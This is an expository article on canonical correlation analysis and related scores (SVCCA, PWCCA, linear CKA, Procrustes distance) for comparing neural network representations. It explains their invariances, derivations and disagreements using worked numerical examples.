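# Canonical correlation analysis as a measure of representational similarity

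## What comparing two representations involves

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how closely two sets of variables, recorded for the same cases, vary together. Hotelling (1936) introduced it in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* for problems such as relating people's mental test scores to their physical measurements. Researchers now also use it to compare the internal activity of two artificial neural networks, or of a network and a brain. These comparisons are part of the study of representational alignment, which Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) define in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* as the extent to which the internal representations of two information-processing systems agree. Neuroscientists, for instance, compare deep networks with recorded neural activity to learn which model best captures a perceptual process.

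### A unit without a counterpart

Suppose two image-recognition networks have the same design, including a layer of 512 units that each output one number per image. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, and the two networks started from different random strengths. Both now classify images about equally well. A researcher shows them the same 10,000 images and records the layer's outputs. Unit 7 in the first network responds strongly to striped animals. Unit 7 in the second does something else, which is expected because training doesn't tie a unit's role to its number. But none of the second network's other 511 units is a good match either. The two networks may have learned different things, or they may have learned the same things but distributed them differently across their units.

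Real networks behave much like this invented example. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied language models of one design that started from five different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of the others, over 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words). To account for chance matches, they then subtracted the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. The excess correlation was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized model and for 4.16% in the small model.

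The cutoff of 0.5 has no principled basis, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and the share of neurons that match depends heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found matches late in training for 11.3% of neurons at a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. The neurons that do match are often easy to interpret (one fires when the previous token contains a comma), but matching individual neurons leaves most of the network unaccounted for.

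### Activity as a table

A representation matrix is a table of activity with one row per example and one column per feature. In the image case it has 10,000 rows and 512 columns. In a brain recording the features might be single neurons, or voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses X and Y for the two matrices. Both have n rows, while X has p₁ columns and Y has p₂, with p₁ no larger than p₂. The number of columns may differ, but the rows must correspond, so row 312 must stand for the same image in both matrices.

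The usual first step is centering, which subtracts each column's mean from that column. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how a constant shift in a feature's activity then no longer affects the comparison.

In a small example with two units and four images, A to D, unit 1 responds to the images with 8, 6, 4 and 2, and unit 2 responds with 5, 7, 1 and 3. The units' mean responses are 5 and 4, so subtracting the means gives the centered columns (3, 1, −1, −3) and (1, 3, −3, −1).

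We can plot each image as a point, with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical. The four points are the corners of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, which tilts upward because the two units tend to rise and fall together. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 5 for each unit alone, but 8 along the long side of the rectangle and 2 along the short side. These two directions are the principal components. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those before it. Here the first accounts for 80% of the total variance.

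The other way to plot the table, used in *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), is to treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to every example. Each unit in the miniature is then a point in a space with four axes, one per image, and each unit in the real layer is a point in a space with 10,000 axes. The layer is the subspace that its units span.

That subspace is the column span, the set of all weighted sums of the features. For example, a quarter of the sum of the two units gives (1, 1, −1, −1). If A and B show animals and C and D show vehicles, this signal cleanly separates animals from vehicles. Neither unit provides it alone, but the next layer could compute it from the pair.

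The rank of the matrix is the number of dimensions in its column span, which here is two. A third unit that always output the sum of the first two would add a column without changing the span or the rank. The number of examples also limits the rank. With four images and centered activations, the rank is at most three, however many units the layer has.

### What a score may ignore

A similarity score takes two representation matrices and returns one number. The score is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either matrix leaves the number unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that such a score cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by that transformation. Choosing an invariance therefore means deciding which kind of difference to ignore.

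Four kinds of change come up again and again. Applied to the miniature case, they give the following coordinates (unit 1 first, then unit 2, or whatever has taken its place):

| Image | Centered activity | Features reordered | Rotated by 45° | Uniformly scaled (doubled) | Invertible linear map (unit 2 replaced by the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (2.8, −1.4) | (6, 2) | (3, 4) |
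| B | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2.8, 1.4) | (2, 6) | (1, 4) |
| C | (−1, −3) | (−3, −1) | (−2.8, −1.4) | (−2, −6) | (−1, −4) |
| D | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−2.8, 1.4) | (−6, −2) | (−3, −4) |

Reordering only swaps the axes, and most scores ignore it, because the numbering of units is arbitrary.

Rotation mixes the features but keeps every distance between images the same. Image A is 2.8 from B and 5.7 from C before and after the rotation. Rotations and reflections make up the orthogonal maps, which include reorderings of the features. In Hotelling's example, the northward and eastward components of wind describe the same wind as its components along any other pair of perpendicular axes.

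Uniform scaling multiplies all distances by the same factor, so their proportions survive.

An invertible linear map is any mixing and rescaling of the features that can be undone, which includes all the changes above. In the last column of the table, unit 1 stays the same and the sum of the two units replaces unit 2. Subtracting unit 1 from the sum recovers unit 2, so no information is lost. Hotelling gave the example of body measurements, where recording shoulder height and total stature gives the same information as recording shoulder height and the distance from the shoulder to the top of the head. Distances between examples do change, however. Image A was twice as far from C as from B before the mixing, and is about four and a half times as far afterward. Replacing both units with their sum would not be invertible, because the difference between them could not be recovered.

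A measure that ignores more differences is not always better. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", so treating a rotated copy as equivalent makes no sense. In most networks the axes have no such labels, and there is a standard reason to think that much of the coordinate system is arbitrary. If an engineer applies an invertible linear map to a layer's output and builds the reverse map into the next layer's weights, the two cancel and the network gives the same answers. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) tests this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The predictions stayed identical up to numerical precision, while the angles between the internal representations of different images changed substantially.

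A measurement that depends on arbitrary coordinates can mislead. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) rotated the internal activity of five language models in ways that left their output unchanged. He then ran parallel analysis, which estimates how many principal components stand out from noise by comparing their variances with those from a copy of the data with each column shuffled independently. Rotation does not change the variances of the real components, but it does change the shuffled copy. In a control comparison that isolated this effect, the estimated number of components changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases.

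CCA ignores every change in the table, up to and including any invertible linear map. It is alignment-invariant in that you don't first have to match the two systems' features one to one or find the right mixture of them. Each row must still represent the same example in both systems. "Alignment" here refers to the arrangement of features, not to aligning AI with human values.

### Whitening

CCA achieves this invariance by first whitening each representation, which means linearly transforming its features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) explains that the term "whitening" comes from white noise, which has the same property.

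In the miniature case, whitening turns the rectangle into a square. One way is to take a quarter of the sum of the two units as the first new feature and half their difference as the second. The images are then at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both features have a variance of 1, and neither predicts the other.

Whitening the last column of the table, where the sum had replaced unit 2, also produces a square of the same size, though it may be rotated or reflected. With any number of features, if two representations differ by an invertible linear map, whitening removes all of the difference except a rotation or reflection. So a score that is unaffected by rotation and reflection is also unaffected by any invertible linear map when it is computed on whitened data, as Kornblith and colleagues describe.

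The picture also shows that whitening discards differences in variance. The long side of the rectangle had four times the variance of the short side, and in the square the two are equal. A faint but real signal along the short side would now count as much as anything along the long side, but if the short side held only noise, noise would now make up half of the representation.

### Four answers and four disputes

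The four main similarity scores differ in which transformations of the representations leave them unchanged. CCA does not change under any invertible linear map of either representation. Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA), which compares the two tables of similarities between examples, is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling but by no other linear map. Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, is unchanged by rotation. Linear predictivity, the share of variance in one representation that linear regression from the other explains, is unchanged by invertible linear maps of the predicting representation but not of the predicted one.

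These answers have different starting points. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) starts from identifiability, the study of how far a model's outputs determine its internal representations, and on that basis treats invariance to linear maps as the most natural choice. Kornblith and colleagues start largely from how networks learn. Because training by gradient descent is sensitive to the relative scale of different directions, they conclude that a similarity score should be too.

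There are four disputes about how to compare representations. The first is whether padding a representation with extra columns should raise its similarity score. The second is how much low-variance directions should count. Whitening gives them the same weight as high-variance ones, while linear CKA largely discounts them. The third is about data, because whitening requires estimating the variance in every direction, and with too few examples even unrelated representations can look similar. The fourth is about computation, because whitening a wide layer requires working with very large matrices.

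### Origins

The geometry behind CCA is older than the statistics. In *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions* (1875), Camille Jordan worked out the angles between flat subspaces in any number of dimensions, where describing how two subspaces lie often takes more than one angle. Hotelling reached the same angles through statistics in 1936. He wanted to find the relations between two sets of measurements that stay the same however the measurements within each set are linearly recombined. He proved that a short list of correlations captures all these relations, and observed that the correlations are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces the two sets span. *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973) gave accurate ways to calculate the angles. CCA spread slowly outside statistics. Karakasis and Saad recall a tutorial writer's remark in 2001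 that it was surprisingly little known in machine learning and signal processing. Raghu and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2017. By their account, nobody had used it to compare deep representations before, although other researchers had used it to compare modeled brain activity with measured activity.

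## The case for canonical correlation

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, consider CCA especially well suited to neural networks because its score is invariant to invertible affine maps (linear maps plus a constant shift). A layer's output typically passes through an affine map before the network uses it again.

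### What the next layer can undo

A fully connected layer computes σ(XW + β), where X is the activity it receives, W holds its weights, β holds one constant per unit, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Suppose an invertible matrix A mixes the incoming features, so that the layer receives XA instead of X. If A⁻¹W replaces W, then XA·A⁻¹W = XW, so the outputs of this layer and everything after it stay the same. Kornblith and colleagues set out the argument in this form and credit it to Raghu and colleagues, but reject its conclusion.

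The same algebra explains why the column span matters. Each unit in the next layer applies σ to a weighted sum of X's columns plus a constant. Two representations with the same span can therefore produce the same inputs to σ, even if no column of one resembles any column of the other. This is why Raghu and colleagues compare subspaces rather than individual neurons.

Some of these changes of coordinates can be made in ordinary trained networks. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and constant, and halving its outgoing weights, doubles the unit's activity without changing the network's output. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) rescaled the units of three trained image classifiers this way by random factors between 0 and 2, and compared the last hidden layer before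 and after on 25,000 images. Linear CKA, corrected for sample-size bias, averaged between 0.90 and 0.94 across the three networks, although each network still computed the same function. Armenta did not run CCA, but every canonical correlation would be 1 because the rescaled columns have the same span.

The drop in linear CKA is modest. Linear CKA between two different architectures was only 0.36 to 0.54, so the rescaled copy still scored as far more similar to the original than any other network did. The experiment shows that linear CKA responds to a change that has no effect on the function, but not that this response would mislead anyone in practice. The main objection to the next-layer argument is that it only concerns a finished network, while training does depend on the coordinates.

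### Deriving the canonical correlations

CCA looks for a weighted sum of X's features and a weighted sum of Y's features that correlate as strongly as possible. Let a and b be the two lists of weights, so that the signals are Xa and Yb. Because the columns are centered, the correlation is

corr(Xa, Yb) = aᵀXᵀYb / √(aᵀXᵀXa · bᵀYᵀYb),

where ᵀ marks the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. The numerator measures how far the signals vary together, and the denominator divides out their sizes.

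The denominator makes the problem awkward, because it depends on how the features within each representation vary and correlate. Whitening removes that dependence. Define

Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2).

The matrix (XᵀX)^(−1/2) is the one that, applied twice, gives the inverse of XᵀX. It exists as long as no feature of X is a weighted sum of the others. If one is, any set of uncorrelated, unit-length columns with the same span can serve as Q_X. The columns of Q_X are uncorrelated and have length 1, since

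Q_XᵀQ_X = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀX (XᵀX)^(−1/2) = I,

where I is the identity matrix. (The miniature example in the previous section gave the whitened features a variance of 1 instead of a length of 1. The two conventions differ by a constant factor, which no correlation depends on.)

Every signal Xa can also be written as Q_Xc, with new weights c = (XᵀX)^(1/2)a, and its length is simply the length of c. The same holds for Yb = Q_Yd. The problem then becomes

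maximize cᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)d over all c and d of length 1.

The matrix Q_XᵀQ_Y has p₁ rows and p₂ columns, and its entries are the correlations between the whitened features of X and those of Y. The singular value decomposition factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the stretch factors are the matrix's singular values. The maximum of cᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)d is the largest singular value, reached when c and d are the corresponding pair of directions.

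That value is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. For the next one, CCA repeats the search among signals uncorrelated with those it has already found. Because of whitening, two signals Q_Xc and Q_Xc′ are uncorrelated exactly when c and c′ are perpendicular. The best remaining pair therefore corresponds to the second singular value, and each later pair to the next singular value. The canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … ≥ ρ_p₁ are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, and all lie between 0 and 1. The signals that achieve them are the canonical variables.

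Two averages turn the list into a single score:

- mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_p₁) / p₁
- mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_p₁²) / p₁

Raghu and colleagues used the mean correlation. In the mean squared version, each ρᵢ² is the share of variance in X's i-th canonical variable that a linear regression on Y explains, so the average is the fraction of variance in whitened X that Y predicts. Squaring also gives weak correlations less weight. A ρ of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the sum instead of 0.3.

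### A worked example

Let x₁, x₂ and e be three signals that are centered, uncorrelated and of length 1. The mixture u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6e also has length 1 because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. We compare the representations X = [x₁, x₂] and Y = [10u, 0.1x₂]. Y contains a noisy copy of x₁ scaled up by a factor of 10 and an exact copy of x₂ scaled down by a factor of 10.

Four images are enough for one such case, with e = (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The last two columns contain a remixed version of Y, explained below.

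| Image | x₁ | x₂ | 10u | 0.1x₂ | u + x₂ | u − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.5 | −7 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

X is already white, so Q_X = [x₁, x₂]. The columns of Y are uncorrelated but have lengths 10 and 0.1. Whitening divides each by its length and gives Q_Y = [u, x₂]. The correlations between the whitened features are 0.8 for x₁ with u, 1 for x₂ with x₂, and 0 for the other two pairs:

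Q_XᵀQ_Y = [0.8, 0; 0, 1]

Suppose two representations X and Y have canonical correlations of 1 and 0.8, and Y has standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 along the corresponding directions. Mean CCA is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.90, and mean squared CCA is (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82. Neither average depends on the scales 0.1 and 10. The direction on which X and Y agree perfectly carries only about 0.01% of Y's variance, yet it supplies more than half of the total correlation.

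Now remix Y's columns. Multiplying 10u by 0.1 and 0.1x₂ by 10 gives u and x₂, and their sum and difference give the new representation [u + x₂, u − x₂]. The step is invertible, since half the sum of the new columns is u and half their difference is x₂. No new column has a correlation above 0.71, in absolute value, with any column of X. Both new columns have length √2 and are uncorrelated, so whitening divides them by √2, and the matrix of correlations becomes

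Q_XᵀQ_Y = [0.57, 0.57; 0.71, −0.71].

Its entries look quite different, but its singular values are still 1 and 0.8. Mean CCA remains 0.90 and mean squared CCA remains 0.82.

### Why remixing never matters

The example follows a general rule that replacing Y with YB, for any invertible matrix B, leaves the column span unchanged. Every weighted sum of the new columns is a weighted sum of the old ones, because (YB)b = Y(Bb). Every weighted sum of the old columns is also a weighted sum of the new ones, because Yb = (YB)(B⁻¹b).

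At each step, CCA selects a signal from the column span of each representation to maximize the correlation between the two, with each signal uncorrelated with the earlier ones. An invertible linear map of either representation changes its columns but not their span, so the same signals are available and the maximum correlation at each step is unchanged. Centering removes constant shifts, so the canonical correlations are invariant to every invertible affine map of either representation.

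The matrix algebra also shows that replacing Y with YB, where B is invertible, leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. After whitening, Y and YB differ only by a rotation or reflection, and multiplying Q_XᵀQ_Y by either does not change its singular values, which are the canonical correlations. In their appendix, Raghu and colleagues work through the algebra only for orthogonal maps, but the column-span argument covers all invertible maps.

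### Whitening and the best rotation

CCA also has a geometric description that places it next to Procrustes distance: whiten both representations, then rotate one to fit the other as closely as possible. To see why, suppose first that X and Y have the same number of features, p. Let R be a rotation or reflection, and measure the remaining mismatch by summing the squared differences between the entries of Q_X and Q_YR. Expanding the squares gives

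‖Q_X − Q_YR‖² = p + p − 2·tr(RᵀQ_YᵀQ_X),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The two p's are the squared sizes of the whitened representations, which no rotation alters. Only the last term depends on R, and its largest possible trace is the sum of the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X. Those are the canonical correlations, so

smallest ‖Q_X − Q_YR‖² = 2p − 2(ρ₁ + … + ρ_p) = 2p(1 − mean CCA).

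Kornblith and colleagues likewise write mean CCA as the sum of these singular values divided by p₁. The singular value decomposition gives the best R directly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the formula for representations in general. If Y has more features than X, R selects p₁ perpendicular directions within whitened Y, and the result is 2p₁(1 − mean CCA).

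In the worked example, whitened X is [x₁, x₂] and whitened Y is [u, x₂], and no rotation improves the fit. The mismatch is x₁ − u = 0.2x₁ − 0.6e, with squared length 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. The formula gives the same value, 2 × 2 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.40. Mean CCA and Procrustes distance thus use the same fitting step, and the substantive difference between them is whether the data are whitened first.

### Models with the same outputs

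The next-layer argument shows that a network could work in other coordinates. Identifiability theory addresses the reverse problem: if two models give the same outputs, must a linear map relate their representations? Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem that answers yes for the last representation in a broad family of models. Each model turns an input x into an embedding f(x), a list of M numbers, and assigns every possible label y an unembedding g(y) of the same length. The product f(x)ᵀg(y) is the label's score, or logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

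p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)), summing over all labels y′.

The family includes many image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

The proof is short. Choose a reference label y₀ and M other labels. For each of the M labels, the logarithm of p(yᵢ | x)/p(y₀ | x) equals f(x)ᵀ(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)). Put the M differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) side by side as the columns of a matrix L, so that Lᵀf(x) lists all the log ratios. If a second model, with embedding f′ and matrix L′, assigns the same probabilities, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input. Provided that L is invertible,

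f(x) = Af′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for every input. The theorem requires a diversity condition, which is that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings each span all M dimensions. This condition lets us choose an invertible L and guarantees that A is also invertible. It can hold only if there are more labels than dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and embedding dimensions in the thousands.

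Any invertible A can arise, because a matching change to the unembeddings keeps all the logits the same. At this layer, a score that changes under some invertible linear maps will therefore rate some pairs of models as different even though they give identical probabilities for every input. CCA avoids that error, but Nielsen and colleagues point out that it also reaches its maximum for linear maps that the unembeddings do not compensate for, in which case the outputs differ. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* gives an example in which mean CCA is 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings, yet the outputs are not equal.

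Separately trained models almost never have exactly equal outputs, so the theorem is useful in practice only if models with nearly equal outputs also have embeddings that are nearly linearly related. Whether they do depends on how we measure the closeness of outputs. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio between two models' probabilities and gives little weight to outcomes to which the reference model assigns low probability. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small even when the embeddings are far from linearly related. In their construction, the two models arrange the clusters of inputs for different labels in different orders, but each input's embedding is closest in direction to the same label's unembedding in both models. Lengthening the unembeddings moves almost all the probability onto that label in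 both models. In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

A milder version appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Of two networks with two-dimensional embeddings, one placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA was 0.55. Because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, this pair shows that trained networks with similar performance can have different representations, but not that trained networks with nearly identical probabilities can.

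Comparing logits directly gives a guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* defines the distance d as the root-mean-square difference between two models' logit vectors, after centering, and proves that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ).

Here m is the number of embedding dimensions, and μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. For instance, if d² is a tenth of mμ, mean CCA must be at least 0.90. The guarantee is weaker when μ is very small, because a small change in the logits can then completely disturb the weakest direction.

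The paper's experiments on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, show the difference in practice. On a synthetic task, students trained to minimize KL divergence and students trained to match logits both classified 99.9% of examples correctly, but their mean CCA with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL-trained students and 0.999 for the logit-trained ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were about 0.52 and 0.77. In a third experiment, a linear classifier could identify attributes such as crest color from the teacher's embeddings of bird images. With the KL-trained students' embeddings, it scored only slightly above chance, whereas with those of one kind of logit-trained student, it came within 17 percentage points of its score with the teacher's. In this experiment, a low mean CCA accompanied a loss of linearly readable information.

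These theorems cover only the last embedding and unembedding. Nielsen and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for intermediate layers as open, so the case for using CCA on those layers still rests mainly on the next layer's ability to undo an invertible linear transformation.

### SVCCA: dropping faint directions

Canonical correlation analysis treats all directions equally, which causes problems when some contain only noise. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-dimensional representation that exactly matches 50 dimensions of a 200-dimensional one. All 50 canonical correlations are 1, whether the other 150 dimensions are noise or useful signals that the smaller representation lacks.

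Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), removes faint directions before the comparison:

1. Find the principal components of each representation and order them by variance.
2. In each representation, keep the smallest number of leading components that together explain 99% of the variance.
3. Run CCA on the retained components and average the canonical correlations, dividing by the smaller number of retained components.

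The main text of the original paper applies the 99% threshold to variance, but the formula in its appendix sums the representation's singular values, and variance is proportional to their squares. If a representation has singular values of 10 and 0.5, the leading component accounts for 99.8% of the variance but only 95% of the summed singular values, so the rule in the main text drops the weaker component and the rule in the appendix keeps it.

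SVCCA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling, which preserve each component's share of the variance. Kornblith and colleagues specify that it is invariant to other invertible maps only if the retained subspace stays the same. In the worked example, 10u accounts for 99.99% of Y's variance, so SVCCA discards x₂ from Y. The best remaining correlation is the 0.8 between u and x₁, so SVCCA is 0.80. In the remixed version [u + x₂, u − x₂], the two directions have equal variance and SVCCA keeps both, so it rises to 0.90 even though the column span is the same.

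Raghu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in real networks. Batch normalization rescales each unit separately, and the similarity between a batch normalization layer and the layer before it was slightly less than perfect. They attribute the shortfall to a change in which directions made up 99% of the variance.

### PWCCA: weighting the correlations

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but takes a weighted average of the canonical correlations. Morcos and colleagues introduced it because the plain mean treats all canonical variables as equally important to a layer, but networks often perform well using only some of a layer's dimensions. In a synthetic test with shared signal and unshared noise, adding noise dimensions lowered the plain mean sharply, SVCCA less, and PWCCA barely at all.

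Let h₁, h₂, … be the canonical variables of X, scaled to length 1, and let x₁, x₂, … here stand for the columns of X in general. The original paper first makes the canonical variables exactly perpendicular, to clear away small numerical errors. It then defines

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| and PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ,

where ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the sum of products of the two signals' values over all examples. A canonical variable gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the original features' activity. Because the weights come from only one of the two representations, swapping X and Y can change the score.

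In the worked example, the weights from X are equal, so PWCCA is 0.90. With weights from Y, the perfectly matched signal x₂ has a weight of 0.1 and u has a weight of 10, so PWCCA is (0.1 × 1 + 10 × 0.8)/10.1 = 0.80. After the remix, both weights are 2 and PWCCA is 0.90.

| Score | Y = [10u, 0.1x₂] | Y = [u + x₂, u − x₂] | Maps that never change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.90 | 0.90 | All invertible linear maps |
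| Mean squared CCA | 0.82 | 0.82 | All invertible linear maps |
| SVCCA | 0.80 | 0.90 | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| PWCCA, weights from Y | 0.80 | 0.90 | Reordering and uniform scaling |

PWCCA is not even invariant to rotation, because the absolute values in αᵢ depend on the axes. For example, if Y = [u + x₂, u], the weights are 2 for u and 1 for x₂, and PWCCA is 0.87. Rotating the two columns by 45° makes the weights equal and raises the score to 0.90. Squaring the products instead of taking absolute values would remove the dependence on the axes. Kornblith and colleagues show that also squaring the correlations gives exactly linear predictivity from Y to X.

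Armenta nevertheless describes PWCCA as invariant to every invertible linear map. That description holds for the rescaled networks only because all the canonical correlations between a network and its rescaled copy are 1, so any weighted average of them is also 1. The worked example shows that the description fails when the correlations differ.

Published definitions of the weights also differ. Gröger and colleagues define αᵢ as the sum of the absolute values of hᵢ itself over all examples, and attribute this rule to the reference implementation of PWCCA. If the canonical variables have length 1, as in the original paper, this weight depends on how evenly the variable spreads over the examples rather than on how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. A signal that is active on a few images therefore gets less weight than one that is moderately active on all of them. For the four images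 in the table, with weights from Y, this rule gives a score of 0.91, while the original formula gives 0.80. The remix does not change the 0.91, because the canonical variables depend only on the column spans. Two studies that both report PWCCA may therefore have used scores with different invariances.

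## The cases for the alternatives: kernel alignment, rotation-only distance and one-way prediction

SVCCA and PWCCA restore some of the variance information that whitening removes. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance keep that information because they whiten neither representation. Linear predictivity whitens only the representation used as the predictor. In the worked example, X = [x₁, x₂] and Y = [10u, 0.1x₂], where u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6e is a noisy copy of x₁. Mean CCA is 0.90 for this pair, but the alternatives range from 0.45 to 0.82.

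### Variance and training

A finished network can work equally well in any invertible linear coordinates, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that the choice of coordinates affects training. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the way that reduces its error fastest, learns first from the directions in which the activity varies most.

Suppose a single output unit learns a weighted sum of Y's two columns by gradient descent on half the squared error. Because the columns are uncorrelated, each step multiplies the remaining error in a column's weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the column's squared length. λ is 100 for 10u and 0.01 for 0.1x₂, so training diverges if η exceeds 0.02. With η = 0.01, the unit learns its weight on 10u in one step but takes about 6,900 steps to get halfway to its weight on 0.1x₂. The remixed version [u + x₂, u − x₂]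 spans the same signals, but both columns have λ = 2, so the unit learns both weights in one step with η = 0.5. CCA treats the two versions of Y as identical, although the next layer would learn from them at very different speeds.

The difference can outlast training if training stops early or the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, because the solution then depends on the scale of the input. Rotation has no such effect under plain gradient descent. If a network's initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, a fixed rotation of its activity does not change the distribution of its training paths. Kornblith and colleagues therefore want a score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling but no other linear map.

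They also found that variance is consistent across training runs. They plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along the first two principal components of the same layer in two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and the two plots arranged the images similarly. In a further analysis, the directions that two networks shared were mainly those with the most variance, and the shared part of the layer just before the output had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Distances between examples depend mostly on these high-variance directions, so they are similar across networks too. Such distances are useful in practice, for instance in style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another.

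In transformers, linear CKA detected structure that depended on scale alone. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models whose layers alternate between attention, which combines information from different words, and feed-forward processing. One operation in each layer rescales every channel separately. After this operation, linear CKA revealed the alternation between the two kinds of layer. CCA could not reveal anything new at that point, because the rescaling does not change its scores.

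This evidence shows that high-variance directions carry information that separately trained networks share, but not that low-variance directions carry none. The training argument also fits plain gradient descent better than it fits some later optimizers. Adam, a widely used optimizer, gives each weight its own step size, so rotation affects it as well. By the same reasoning, a score for networks trained with Adam should not ignore rotation either.

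### Linear CKA

For each representation, linear CKA builds a table with one row and one column per example. The entry for two examples is their dot product, the sum of the products of their coordinates. The tables are XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between them when we treat each as one long list of numbers:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula uses products of features because multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖². Either route works, and neither requires whitening.

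In the four-image version of the worked example, image A's dot products with B, C and D are 0, 0 and −0.5 in X, and about 7, −49 and −7 in Y. A is therefore most unlike D in X but most unlike C in Y.

The relation to CCA is easiest to see through principal components. Let s₁, s₂, … be the principal component signals of X, scaled to length 1, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be their squared lengths before scaling, which are proportional to their variances. Let t₁, t₂, … and λ′₁, λ′₂, … be the same quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

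- mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨sᵢ, tⱼ⟩² / p₁
- linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ⟨sᵢ, tⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼλ′ⱼ²)

Mean squared CCA and linear CKA both add up the squared correlations between every principal component of X and every principal component of Y. Mean squared CCA gives each pair the same weight, while linear CKA weights each pair by the product of the two components' variances.

In the worked example, the only nonzero squared correlations are 0.64, between x₁ and u, and 1, between x₂ and its copy. Their average is the mean squared CCA of 0.82. In linear CKA, the weights are 100 and 0.01:

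linear CKA = (100 × 0.64 + 0.01 × 1) / (√2 × 100) = 0.45.

The perfect match on x₂ contributes less than 0.02% of the numerator. But the noise in u explains only part of the low score. If u were an exact copy of x₁, linear CKA would still be 0.71, because the variance of X is split evenly between two directions and nearly all the variance of Y is in one. Linear CKA therefore reflects differences both in which signals are present and in how strong they are. After the remix, the directions of Y have equal variance and linear CKA rises to 0.82, the same as mean squared CCA.

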